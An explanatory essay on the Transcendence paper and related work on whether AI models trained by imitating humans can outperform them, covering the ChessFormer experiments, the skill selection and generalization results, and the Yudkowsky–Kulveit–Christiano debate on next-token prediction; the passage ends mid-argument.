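# Edwin Zhang's Transcendence paper and whether imitating humans limits what AI models can do

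## What the Transcendence paper proved and what its chess models did

Generative models, including the language models behind today's chatbots, first learn by imitation. During training, a model adjusts its probabilities to match a large body of human choices, such as the next word of a text or the next move of a chess game. Researchers call this imitation learning, and it does not reward the model for choosing well. A model trained this way therefore seems able to equal the people it copies at best, so one that copies weak chess players would play weak chess.

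In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that a perfect copy of a group of players cannot beat the best of them, but that a small change in how the model picks its moves can remove this limit. They also trained three chess models on games between players below a fixed rating, and two of the three played well above it. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model scores higher on a task than the best single expert whose data it learned from. An expert here is any source of training data, however weak, so a beginner at chess counts as one.

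Edwin Zhang, the lead author, was a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard when the group did the work. According to Zhang's homepage, Zhang joined OpenAI as a safety researcher in July 2024. Zhang has since moved to Isara Laboratories in San Francisco. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* article that Zhang co-wrote, lists Isara as Zhang's present address.

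In a blog post for a general audience, also titled *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) explain the idea with an imagined chess game in an auditorium. Ben, who has never played chess, faces Shannon, a decent player rated 1400. The crowd is made up of players rated 1000 who all want Ben to win and shout out a move each time it is his turn. Each of them sometimes blunders, but mostly at different moments, so if Ben always plays the loudest suggestion, he avoids most of the blunders and plays better than anyone in the crowd. A similar effect in an older program, Maia 1, was the main inspiration for the project. Other researchers trained Maia 1 to imitate Lichess players rated between 1100 and 1200, but it consistently reaches about 1500 on that site.

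### Why a perfect copy cannot beat the best expert

The formal setting is simple. An input x is a question or a chess position, an output y is an answer or a move, and a reward r(x, y) measures how good y is as a response to x. An expert f gives every possible output a probability, f(y|x). The expert's score, R(f), is the reward it earns on average over a set of test inputs. The training data come from k experts. For each input, chance picks one of them, all equally likely, and that expert supplies the output. Someone who looks only at the data therefore sees one blended expert:

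f̄(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)] / k

Imitation learning minimises cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model's probabilities fit the data. With unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model, the best fit is f̄. The paper defines transcendence as the case where the learned model's score exceeds the highest of R(f₁), …, R(fₖ).

Proposition 1 is that this never happens. To get the learned model's expected reward on an input, multiply each output's probability under f̄ by its reward and add up. Since f̄ is a plain average of the experts' probabilities, the sum is a plain average of the experts' expected rewards. Averaging over test inputs preserves this, so

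R(f̄) = [R(f₁) + R(f₂) + … + R(fₖ)] / k,

and an average cannot exceed its largest member. A perfect imitator behaves like someone who, before every answer, draws an expert's name from a hat and lets that expert reply. It does as well as the typical expert, which is usually worse than the best one.

The proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to supply the data for any given input. If instead one expert knew openings, another knew endgames, and each supplied data only on the positions they knew, a perfect imitator would play every position like the right specialist and beat both with no further help. Zhang and colleagues note that uneven sampling of this kind might allow transcendence, and leave the question to later work.

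Another gap matters more for chess. Proposition 1 concerns one answer at a time, on a fixed set of inputs, whereas a chess rating depends on whole games. For example, a game might have two critical moments, and a player must get both right to win. One expert always gets the first right and the second wrong, and the other does the reverse, so neither ever wins. A model that picks one of the experts at random to imitate at each moment gets both right one time in four, so it beats both experts without any change to its probabilities. The proposition is a sound guide to single decisions, but only an experiment can settle whether it also holds for full games.

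### What a lower temperature does

Temperature, written τ, is a setting that users can change to sharpen or flatten a model's probabilities before it picks an output. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling, which favours the large ones. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely output approaches 1.

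Two imaginary experts are enough to show the effect. They face a position with three possible moves. Only the middle move is correct, and it earns a reward of 1, while the other two earn 0.

| | Move 1 | Move 2 (correct) | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Expert B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average of A and B (temperature 1) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average at temperature 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
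| Average at temperature 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Average at temperature near 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each expert scores 0.4, and so does the average, as Proposition 1 requires. But A and B favour different wrong moves. Averaging halves the probability of each wrong move and leaves the correct move at 0.4, so the correct move becomes the most likely, and a low temperature then pushes its probability towards 1. If B made the same mistake as A, the average would be 0.6, 0.4, 0, and a temperature near zero would give the correct move a probability close to 0, which is worse than either expert. A low temperature amplifies whichever move the experts favour on average, right or wrong. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a later paper on the same effect, accordingly requires uncorrelated errors for this kind of gain.

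Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts. The model adds up the experts' probabilities, including the weight they give to moves they usually reject. If each expert in the table instead voted only for its favourite move, moves 1 and 3 would get one vote each and the correct move would get none. The paper connects the majority vote to a long line of work on ensembles, where many weak predictors pool their answers, and to weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model outperforms the weaker supervisor that labelled its data.

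In general, sampling from the imitator beats every expert at all temperatures below some threshold if and only if always picking the imitator's most probable output beats every expert (Proposition 2). This is because as the temperature τ goes to zero, the sampled distribution approaches the most-probable-output rule, so the expected reward approaches that rule's reward. The proposition gives no value for the threshold, and it does not show that picking the most probable output works well, which depends on the experts.

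The temperature formula printed in the paper differs slightly from the one in common use. It applies the softmax function (exponentiate, then rescale) to the probabilities themselves, whereas practical samplers raise them to the power 1/τ. Under the paper's formula, the correct move in the table gets only about 0.38 at temperature 0.5, less than either expert gives it, and exceeds 0.4 only at temperatures below about 0.35. But both formulas select the most probable output as the temperature approaches zero, and the proofs rely only on that limit, so the propositions still hold.

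Two further results describe experts for whom the method is sure to work. Proposition 3 takes a single expert who knows the best output but, with some probability ρ, picks at random instead. Suppose there are 30 legal moves, one of them best, and the expert picks at random nine times out of ten. The best move still gets a probability of 0.13, against 0.03 for each of the others. A model that imitates only this player plays perfectly at a low enough temperature, because lowering the temperature removes the player's random mistakes.

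In Proposition 4 there are k experts, each perfect on one portion of the inputs and guessing at random on the rest. The test has to draw on at least two of the portions, since otherwise one expert would already be perfect and impossible to beat. On any given input, one expert knows the answer and the other k − 1 guess. With ten experts and 30 moves, the best move again gets a probability of 0.13 and each of the others 0.03, the same distribution as the erratic player above. Both propositions use the same arithmetic, which works because the guesses spread evenly. But real people who do not know something often share a misconception about it. If the nine who do not know all prefer the same bad move, the low-temperature model plays that move.

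### The ChessFormer experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested whether human errors are scattered enough in chess, where ratings are an accepted measure of skill. Their data were about a billion human games played from January to October 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site. They trained three models, each a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) with 50 million parameters. ChessFormer 1000 was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, while the caps for ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500 were 1300 and 1500. Zhang and Malach put the average player's rating at about 1500, so ChessFormer 1000 learned from distinctly weak play.

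The models learned chess by predicting the next character in games written in ordinary chess notation. Their training data contained only the moves and result of each game, with no board positions, rules or player ratings. In testing, a model could produce illegal moves, and it lost the game if it failed to produce a legal one in five attempts.

The team rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three strength levels of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. They had first rated those levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142 through several hundred games against Maia bots on Lichess. A ChessFormer's rating is therefore comparable to a human's only indirectly, through Stockfish and Maia, and it is based on a modest sample of 300 games.

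The results follow the theory closely. At a temperature of 0.001, where the model nearly always plays its most probable move, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. Even the lower figure is 450 points above that model's cap. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 450 points below an opponent scores about 7 per cent against them, so the gap is far larger than the measurement error. At higher temperatures the models did not pass their caps, which agrees with Proposition 1, although the proof does not strictly cover whole games. ChessFormer 1500 did not pass its cap at any temperature.

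To find where the gain comes from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. At each of the model's turns, about 38 a game, they drew 100 alternative moves from the same model at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. They repeated the comparison for temperature 0.75.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Plays Stockfish's first choice | Plays one of its top three | Plays one of its top five |
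|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The lowest temperature adds an average of 2.15 percentage points to the chance of winning from a position. The gain is small in most positions and more than five points in a few, as one would expect if weak players mostly play sensible moves and lose through occasional blunders. In one of the paper's examples, White has pinned a black rook against the queen, and every move except rook to e4 loses heavily. At temperature 1 the model spreads its probability over several moves, but as the temperature falls, nearly all of it shifts to rook to e4.

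The improved player is still modest. In the same table, it picks the engine's preferred move less than a third of the time, and its average chance of winning against the weakest Stockfish level is below one half. Zhang and Malach call the result a "clean" 1500-rated player, one without the scattered mistakes. The Transcendence paper states that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

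### Why ChessFormer 1500 failed

"Transcendence" suggests that the data for the model trained on players rated up to 1500 were not diverse enough. A player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with noise added, so removing the noise yields a 1500 player. The same doesn't work between 1500 and 2000, because the stronger player has knowledge that averaging the weaker players' moves can't supply.

To test this, they measured how much players disagree. They sampled a million games from each of the three datasets and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which left between 2,681 and 3,169 positions per dataset. They then computed the entropy of the moves played in each position. Entropy is zero when everyone plays the same move and highest when all legal moves are equally common. Dividing it by its maximum for the number of legal moves puts every position on a scale from 0 to 1.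 Average entropy was highest in the data capped at 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500, as the explanation predicts.

This is weak support. Almost every position after about move 16 is unique until the endgame, so the measurement leaves out most of the middlegame, where many of the decisive blunders must occur. Entropy also doesn't depend on which move is most popular. If the average in the two-expert example had been 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 instead of 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, the entropy would have been the same, but a low temperature would have produced the wrong move every time. Entropy doesn't distinguish a crowd of consistent players who disagree from a single erratic player either, though Propositions 3 and 4 treat these as different sources of the gain. The graph also has only three points, one for each model.

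All three models finished near 1500, whatever games they were trained on. Another possible explanation is that a 50-million-parameter model can't play much better than that when its input is the text of the game and not the board. Training an identical model on stronger players would distinguish between the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report doing this. If that model also stopped near 1500, the limit would come from the model itself.

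*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a later chess transformer that also learned only by imitating human games and plays without looking ahead. It reaches a rating of 1837 against a strength-limited Stockfish. That rating is on Stockfish's own scale, so it cannot be compared directly with ChessFormer's Lichess rating of 1500, but it suggests that imitation is not inherently limited to that level. However, the newer model has 210 million parameters, learned from players rated 1800 and above, and chooses only among legal moves. Any of these could explain its strength.

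### Two tests outside chess

The clearest evidence for the role of diversity comes from a toy model in which the researchers controlled the experts. The task was to sort random points in 100 dimensions into ten classes according to a fixed linear rule. Each of five experts used a copy of the rule with independent random noise in its coefficients. The researchers trained a linear model on 10,000 points, each labeled by a randomly chosen expert, and compared its accuracy with that of the best expert. The trained model was more accurate when the noise was large and the temperature low. This fully meets the definition of transcendence, since the best expert is known and the comparison is direct. However, the experts' errors were independent by design, and increasing the noise made each expert less accurate as well as making the experts more different, so noisier experts were also easier to beat.

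Zhang and colleagues also tested several pretrained language models, from 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. The models scored better at lower temperatures, which the researchers present as support for the same denoising mechanism in language. But the experiment compares the models' scores only across temperatures, not with the scores of the people who wrote their training text. For a model trained on a vast mixture of documents, it would be hard to identify the best of those people or say how well that person would do on the questions. The results show that these models answer better when they stick to their most probable output, but they don't show transcendence.

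## Whether averaging out errors counts as superhuman ability

Critics of the Transcendence paper accepted that ChessFormer outplayed the people it had learned from. They complained that statisticians had known about this effect of averaging out errors for about a century, and that "transcendence" was an absurdly grand name for it.

### An old effect under a new name

In 1906 the English scientist Francis Galton collected about 800 tickets from a livestock fair competition to guess how much an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, 9 pounds above the true weight of 1,198. Most visitors were further off, but their high and low guesses cancelled out. Nobody concluded that the crowd had superhuman ability, and the critics see no better reason to conclude this about a chess model that pools the moves of weak players.

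Averaging out errors can improve on even a single person's judgment. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg used 29 clinicians' ratings of 861 patients on a scale from neurotic to psychotic, based only on the patients' personality test scores. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to predict the clinician's ratings, without using the patients' real diagnoses. These formulas matched the diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians did, with an average correlation of 0.31 against 0.28. A tired clinician may rate two identical profiles differently. The formula keeps the clinician's usual way of weighing the scores and leaves out the lapses, much as a low temperature does for the erratic player in Proposition 3. But it also keeps the clinician's consistent mistakes. A formula fitted to the real diagnoses reached 0.46, so removing the lapses achieved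 only about a sixth of the possible gain.

The critics also argue that the benefit fades among strong players, where it would matter most for building AI that overtakes the best humans. ChessFormer 1500 had already failed to beat its rating cap. Badanin has since trained 14 further versions of a chess transformer rated 1886, each on the games of one elite player, and had each version play 1,000 games against Stockfish. Twelve of them finished between 1870 and 1909, within the margin of error around the starting model's rating. The copy of Wesley So finished one point above that range and the copy of Hikaru Nakamura finished below it. Both men hold ratings far above 2000, so the copies fell well short of the originals even allowing for different rating scales. Each version learned from one player and only a few thousand games, so this is not a clean test of averaging, but it does suggest that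 models of this kind fall short of grandmasters for reasons other than scattered blunders.

Zhang and colleagues concede much of this. They expected people worried about superintelligence to cite the work as evidence of a threat, and replied that it shows no novel abstract reasoning, "just denoising of errors". But they also look forward to models that "not only match but exceed human expertise across diverse applications", so the complaint about tone has some basis. The newsletter essay *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* welcomes the paper because it offers a specific mechanism in place of loose talk about machines that think, and treats it as a start on studying AI as a channel for collective intelligence. Both camps accept the mechanism but disagree about what to call it and whether the result has any bearing on stronger AI.

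The comparison with Galton's ox is incomplete because every visitor at the fair looked at the same animal, whereas almost every middlegame position in chess is new and has no votes to count. The model has to predict how the crowd would have voted. Zhang and colleagues admit that their theory assumes experts who cover every position. As a partial answer, they map the model's internal representations, where positions group together by who is winning, but this evidence is suggestive at best. Goldberg's formulas could also rate patients the clinician had never met, but extending a crowd's judgment to unseen chess positions, using only the text of games, is much harder than adding up a few test scores.

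### Whom the model has to beat

The disagreement is partly about the word "superhuman", which can refer to several standards. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, an essay written several months before the Transcendence paper, distinguishes four. A model might make smaller errors than people make on average, than their pooled answer does, than the best individual does, or than whoever is best on each question does. An invented example with two judges at a fair shows how much these standards can differ.

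| | Ox (true weight 1,200 lb) | Pig (true weight 300 lb) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1,210 | 350 | 30 |
| Judge B | 1,150 | 290 | 30 |
| Average of the two guesses | 1,180 | 320 | 20 |
| Better guess on each animal | 1,210 | 290 | 10 |

A model that reports the average of the two judges' estimates beats both judges overall, which is all that transcendence requires. But it only matches their pooled judgment, and for each animal one of the judges came closer. To be more accurate than either judge was on either animal, the model would need an error below 10.

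ChessFormer outperforms the best individual, if the rating cap stands in for that person. It cannot meaningfully outperform the crowd's pooled judgment, because in theory a model at a low temperature reproduces the crowd's vote. However, the pooled judgment is not always harder to beat than the best individual, since one very good judge can outperform the average of a poor crowd.

Cunningham argues that cancelling noise and combining specialists can meet every standard except the last. Many tests could not detect the further ability the last one requires, because they use human answers as the answer key. For example, if people label the photographs, a model that correctly spots a dog everyone missed gets a lower score.

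### Following the people who know the subject

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, which Natalie Abreu wrote with Zhang, Malach and Saphra from the original team, responds to the charge that models can outperform the experts they imitate only by averaging out errors. It describes three ways they can do so, and calls averaging skill denoising. In skill selection, the model follows the experts who know the subject of each question. In skill generalization, it combines what several experts know to answer a question that none of them could.

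Skill selection drops the assumption behind Proposition 1 that every expert is equally likely to supply each answer. Real writers choose their topics, and a lawyer comments on law more often than a chemist does. Let g(i|x) be the probability that a piece of text about question x came from expert i. A perfect imitator then learns a weighted average of the experts' answers,

f̄(y|x) = g(1|x) f₁(y|x) + … + g(k|x) fₖ(y|x),

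and the weights can change from one question to the next.

Suppose there are two specialists. Each is always right on their own half of the questions and always wrong on the other half, and each writes 90 per cent of the text on their own half. On any question, 90 per cent of the training text is then right, so a model that imitates it gives the right answer with probability 0.9. The model beats both specialists, who each score 0.5 overall, without needing a low temperature.

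Theorem 2.1 gives a condition that any such case with two experts, a and b, must meet. Write r_a(x) and r_b(x) for the average reward that each expert earns on question x. Then transcendence requires that, averaged over the test questions,

[r_a(x) − r_b(x)] × [g(a|x) − g(b|x)] > 0.

The condition requires that the expert who writes more about a question tends to be the better one on it. The specialists meet it easily. On every question, the better expert is ahead by 1 in reward and by 0.8 in share of the text, so the product is 0.8. If both experts always write the same amount, the second bracket is zero and transcendence is impossible, as in Proposition 1. The theorem describes a model that samples at temperature 1, so it does not rule out a further gain from a lower temperature.

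The model differs from expert a only when it answers as b would, so its average advantage over a is the average of g(b|x)[r_b(x) − r_a(x)]. Its advantage over b is the average of g(a|x)[r_a(x) − r_b(x)]. Transcendence means that both are positive, and adding them gives the condition above. But a sum can be positive when one of its parts is negative, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Selection helps only if each expert is better than the other on some questions. If a is right 90 per cent of the time on every question, b is right half the time, and a writes 90 per cent of the text, the product is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which meets the condition. Yet the model scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, which is worse than a's 0.9.

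Cunningham reached a similar conclusion in 2023, that language models work so well because people mostly write about what they know. By the same reasoning, models should fail on subjects where the people who write the most are the least accurate. Cunningham suggests conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as possible examples.

### Tests with invented facts

To test the three routes separately, Abreu's team needed experts whose knowledge they could control. They took the structure of a network of real facts and had a language model replace the names with fictional ones, so that no model could already have been trained on the facts. The fictional network had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as who wrote a certain film or where a certain person died. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs about these entities. The team trained small language models on the paragraphs and asked them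 to complete sentences stating the true facts.

In the skill denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and believed something false about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent, the model answered more than 80 per cent correctly when it always picked its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. The large gain makes sense because about 20 of the 100 experts agree on the truth for a typical fact, while the other 80 make independent errors that can scatter over many entities, so the truth is usually the most common answer.

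The skill-selection experiment was meant to test the harder case, where people share their mistakes. The team divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert a different accuracy in each one, so that an expert knew either 1 or 10 per cent of all the facts. They also varied how strictly the experts kept to their own subjects, with 1 the strictest setting. An expert who knows nothing about a cluster writes nothing about it at 1, but at 0.8, the lowest value tested, writes a fifth of its facts, all wrong. With enough experts, the model became nearly perfect at both levels of knowledge, and it did better the more strictly the experts kept to their subjects.

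That range is generous. If one expert in a hundred knows a fact and the other 99 know nothing about its cluster, then at 0.8 those 99 produce about 20 false statements for each true one. The model can then find the truth only if the false statements differ from one another, which is again the assumption behind denoising. If the non-specialists in a large crowd share a mistake, the specialists together have to write more about the subject than all the non-specialists do, not just more per person.

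### Questions that no expert could answer

Skill generalization comes closest to what people usually mean by superhuman. Each test question needed two facts from different experts, such as which award a film's screenwriter had received. One expert knew who wrote the film and another knew about the award, but no expert knew both. The team trained a larger model, with a billion parameters, on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step examples in which one expert did know both parts.

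| Method | Accuracy on two-step questions that no expert could answer |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Single facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Reasoning written out | Over 60% |

The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so its difficulty was in combining them. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples in training. Varying the phrasing of the single facts helped a little, but varying the phrasing of the two-step examples did not. Letting the model name the screenwriter first and then the award produced the large gain.

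According to the paper, writing out the steps turns generalization into selection, because each step is a question that some expert can answer. No single expert can give the full answer, but two experts could work it out by asking each other. Voting alone would fail, because no expert has the full answer to vote for. These results therefore go beyond Galton's kind of averaging but stay within what the experts collectively know.

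Abreu's team argue that a model will combine facts when this is the simpler way to fit its data. It could memorise every two-step answer, which takes one entry per example. Or it could store each single fact once and do two lookups in a row, which takes one entry per fact plus a fixed overhead. If training favours the smaller table, the model should switch to combining once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than the overhead. Here there were 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, so the model should have combined facts unless the overhead was above about 25,500 entries. Under standard training, it still got about two-thirds of the unseen questions wrong. Either the overhead is very large for a real transformer, or training favours simple solutions less strongly than the team assume.

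All of this took place in an artificial world where each fact had a clear answer that the team could check, and the experts did not copy each other, argue or follow fashions, as human writers do. Models of this size also do not show how well much larger ones combine knowledge. For real language, Cunningham offered only suggestive cases. GPT-3, an early large language model, could answer questions in Catalan although Catalan made up just 0.02 per cent of its training text. This implies that it could tell Catalan speakers things that none of them had written in their language. Cunningham had found no clear-cut question that a language model could answer but no human could.

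### Finding what nobody knew

A group of experts may also lack the knowledge altogether, however well someone combines what its members know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* calls an advance beyond this point skill discovery and leaves it outside its framework. Two of Cunningham's five mechanisms reach towards it. (The other three correspond closely to denoising, selection and generalization.)

A model may surpass people by making better assumptions about what patterns to expect. Suppose its training text includes long astronomical records with a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. If asked whether there is a cycle, a good imitator says no, as an astronomer would. But it may give the right position when asked to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", because the cycle helps to predict the next entry. This is close to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that predicting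 text can demand more ability than writing it. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had done this.

The other mechanism is tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a good summary or a persuasive advertisement without being able to write one. A model that has learned their judgment can search for the text they would rate highest. Cunningham cites a system whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time, but doubts the comparison was fair, because the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters wanted. That system also learned from ratings of its own output, which goes beyond imitation.

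*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) describes an experiment closer to discovery. It tested whether a model that had only seen arithmetic without zero could work out how zero behaves. The models learned from 10,000 short sums such as 4+9−8+8=13, in which the symbol 0 appeared in answers like 10 and 20 but never as a number by itself. The test problems used zero as a number, as in 3−3=0 or 2+6+0=8. Some of the models had first learned English from a large body of text with all mathematical symbols removed, so that any benefit would come from language and not from arithmetic in the text.

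None of the models generalised successfully to zero, whether or not they had learned English. They handled another digit that the researchers left out in the same way, so the problem was not simply that the number was unfamiliar. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and those that had learned English needed about half as many. In this setting, the models could learn a new idea quickly, but only when someone gave them examples of it.

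The main models had at most 124 million parameters and learned only by imitation, so the result cannot be extended to today's leading systems, which are far larger and also learn from rewards. The test is also hard for people. Babylonian scribes had a mark for an empty place in a number, but Zeng and colleagues estimate that more than 2,400 years passed before the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta defined zero as a number in 628.

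## Whether predicting human text has a human ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that the task of predicting human text has no limit at the human level. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The essay is about GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, and its pretraining. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text.

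### Why prediction can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be far harder than writing it, so a model that predicts the internet may need to be cleverer than any human, though many people assume it never would because humans wrote the internet. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer picks 83 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8051, 83, 97". A model that reads from left to right has to factor 8051 to predict the numbers that follow. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them quickly, but no published method can recover them from the product in practice.

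Hashes work the same way. A hash function turns any text into a short scrambled string, and is designed to be easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can write a list of hashes, each followed by its original text, but a model would have to reverse the hash function to predict the text after each hash. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT to factor large numbers, only that a predictor may need abilities the writer lacks.

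Predicting ordinary text is hard in similar ways. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model has to predict the outcome of an experiment that scientists ran because they didn't know what would happen. It also has to predict which mistakes people make. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess their errors and perform them. Guessing correctly doesn't make her as error-prone as the person she plays.

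The training penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is a prime factor of a number, the penalty is about 6.9 for a model that gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance, 0.7 for one that gave it a 1 in 2 chance, and almost zero for one that can factor the number. The penalty keeps falling as the model's predictions become better than the best human's, so training continues to reward improvement.

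Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add an example from astronomy in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the late 1500s Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets night after night but never found the law behind them. Johannes Kepler later used these records to show that planets move in ellipses. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that learns only from texts written up to 1601 and has to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. It would do better if it predicted more accurately where Mars would appear, so training would reinforce any part of the model that worked out how planets move.

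That reward might be tiny, though. Before Kepler settled on an ellipse, he had a circular orbit for Mars that missed Brahe's positions by at most eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. He rejected it only because he knew that Brahe's measurements were more accurate than that. A language model that used the circular orbit would predict most of each entry correctly. Discovering the ellipse would improve its predictions for the last digits of some entries, in a body of text that is almost entirely about other things.

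Yudkowsky and Soares concede that modern language models look "not quite there yet" and add in a note that models trained on orbital trajectories fail to apply Newtonian mechanics. They drafted the answer in early 2025 and acknowledge in a later note that AI had since begun to do new mathematical work.

### What a limited model learns

The best-known replies to Yudkowsky's essay accept that the task has no human ceiling but dispute how much follows from this. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that the task is "of unlimited difficulty" in the limit. But he argued that we can infer very little about a system from the difficulty of the task it attempts. Trying to predict winning lottery numbers doesn't make someone a genius. Human brains also constantly predict their next sensory input, and to do that perfectly they would have to understand everything in the observable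 universe that can be understood. What a system learns depends on its design and on how it can most efficiently reduce its errors with limited computing power.

Kulveit's argument also weakens the comparison with the actress. No realistic mind could predict a person's random errors. For systematic errors, the prediction method that takes the least computation may be to copy the faulty process that produces them. A model that does this makes the same errors as the person without also computing the correct answer.

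*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, illustrates both possibilities with a medical example it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors who don't understand a new disease write down that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A weak model predicts the fever because "cough" and "fever" often appear together. To become more accurate, a model eventually needs something like a theory of the disease. Kulveit asks whether training gets that far before the model runs out of capacity or data.

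Some evidence suggests that superhuman prediction isn't very useful by itself. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, a forum post from the time of GPT-3, reports that language models were already better than people at the task they are trained on. Yet GPT-3 was plainly worse than people at most intellectual work. The training penalty counts every token equally, and most tokens depend on phrasing and topic. A model can therefore predict the average token much better than people do, even if it is much worse at predicting the few tokens that contain the answer to a hard question.

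Kulveit objected most to Yudkowsky's statement that GPT's task is, as "naked mathematical truth", harder than being an actual human. Yudkowsky clarified in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that he meant that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He was answering people who think a model can't gain abilities beyond those of the humans whose text it imitates. A later reviewer called the clarification a retreat to a weaker claim, but that claim is still enough to refute the idea of a built-in ceiling. Kulveit accepted that conclusion but still rejected part of the reasoning.

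Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, made a similar point with a variant of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and moves at random still wins a third of the time, without showing any impressive ability.

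Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking "in order to" predict what a person would write, or "via" predicting it. In the first case, the model resembles the actress, who draws on her own understanding to perform. In the second, it copies the steps of human reasoning, which lead it to correct conclusions for the same reason they work for people. He suggested comparing a model's direct predictions of how a news story will turn out with the forecasts it reaches by predicting what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the same story. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copied human reasoning.

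In 2023 Christiano thought each method was better in some ways. Models had picked up tacit knowledge about news that people lack, but copying human steps seemed more useful for most economically valuable work. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* reports a gain from writing out the steps, which fits this view, at least for small models. If models became good enough at prediction, Christiano expected them to be much smarter than people and to benefit little from human steps, but he expected AI to transform the world long before that point.

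Some of what happens inside a model is clearly not a copy of human thought. Scott Alexander describes one case in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Researchers at Anthropic found that when their model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, it represents its position in the line on helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating these curves. Alexander argues that prediction shaped the model roughly the way evolution shaped people, and that neither process describes how the result thinks. Predicting line breaks is easy, so this example shows a non-human method but not a superhuman ability.

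### How Yudkowsky and Proposition 1 can both be right

Proposition 1 proves that a perfect copy of a group of experts cannot outscore the best of them. This limit applies to the score a model gets when it acts out its predictions. It doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim, which is about the ability a model needs to predict well.

Suppose that in some chess position half of all weak players take a pawn and fall into a trap, 30 per cent find the winning move and 20 per cent retreat. A perfect predictor of their play gives these moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It may have to recognise the trap to get these numbers right, but if it chooses its own moves with the same probabilities, it still falls into the trap half the time. At a temperature near zero it falls in almost every time, because taking the pawn is the most popular move.

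The model may not have that understanding either, since it could simply have learned that weak players like to take pawns. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the user titotal predicted that a future GPT trained only on human chess games would use its capacity to model how someone like Magnus Carlsen thinks, and would lose badly to Stockfish.

Tom Shlomi, another commenter, answered that the order of the text matters. If the training data name the winner before the moves, a user can ask the model to continue a game that White wins. By Bayes' rule, the model then chooses White's moves with probabilities

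P(move | White wins) ∝ P(move) × P(White wins | move).

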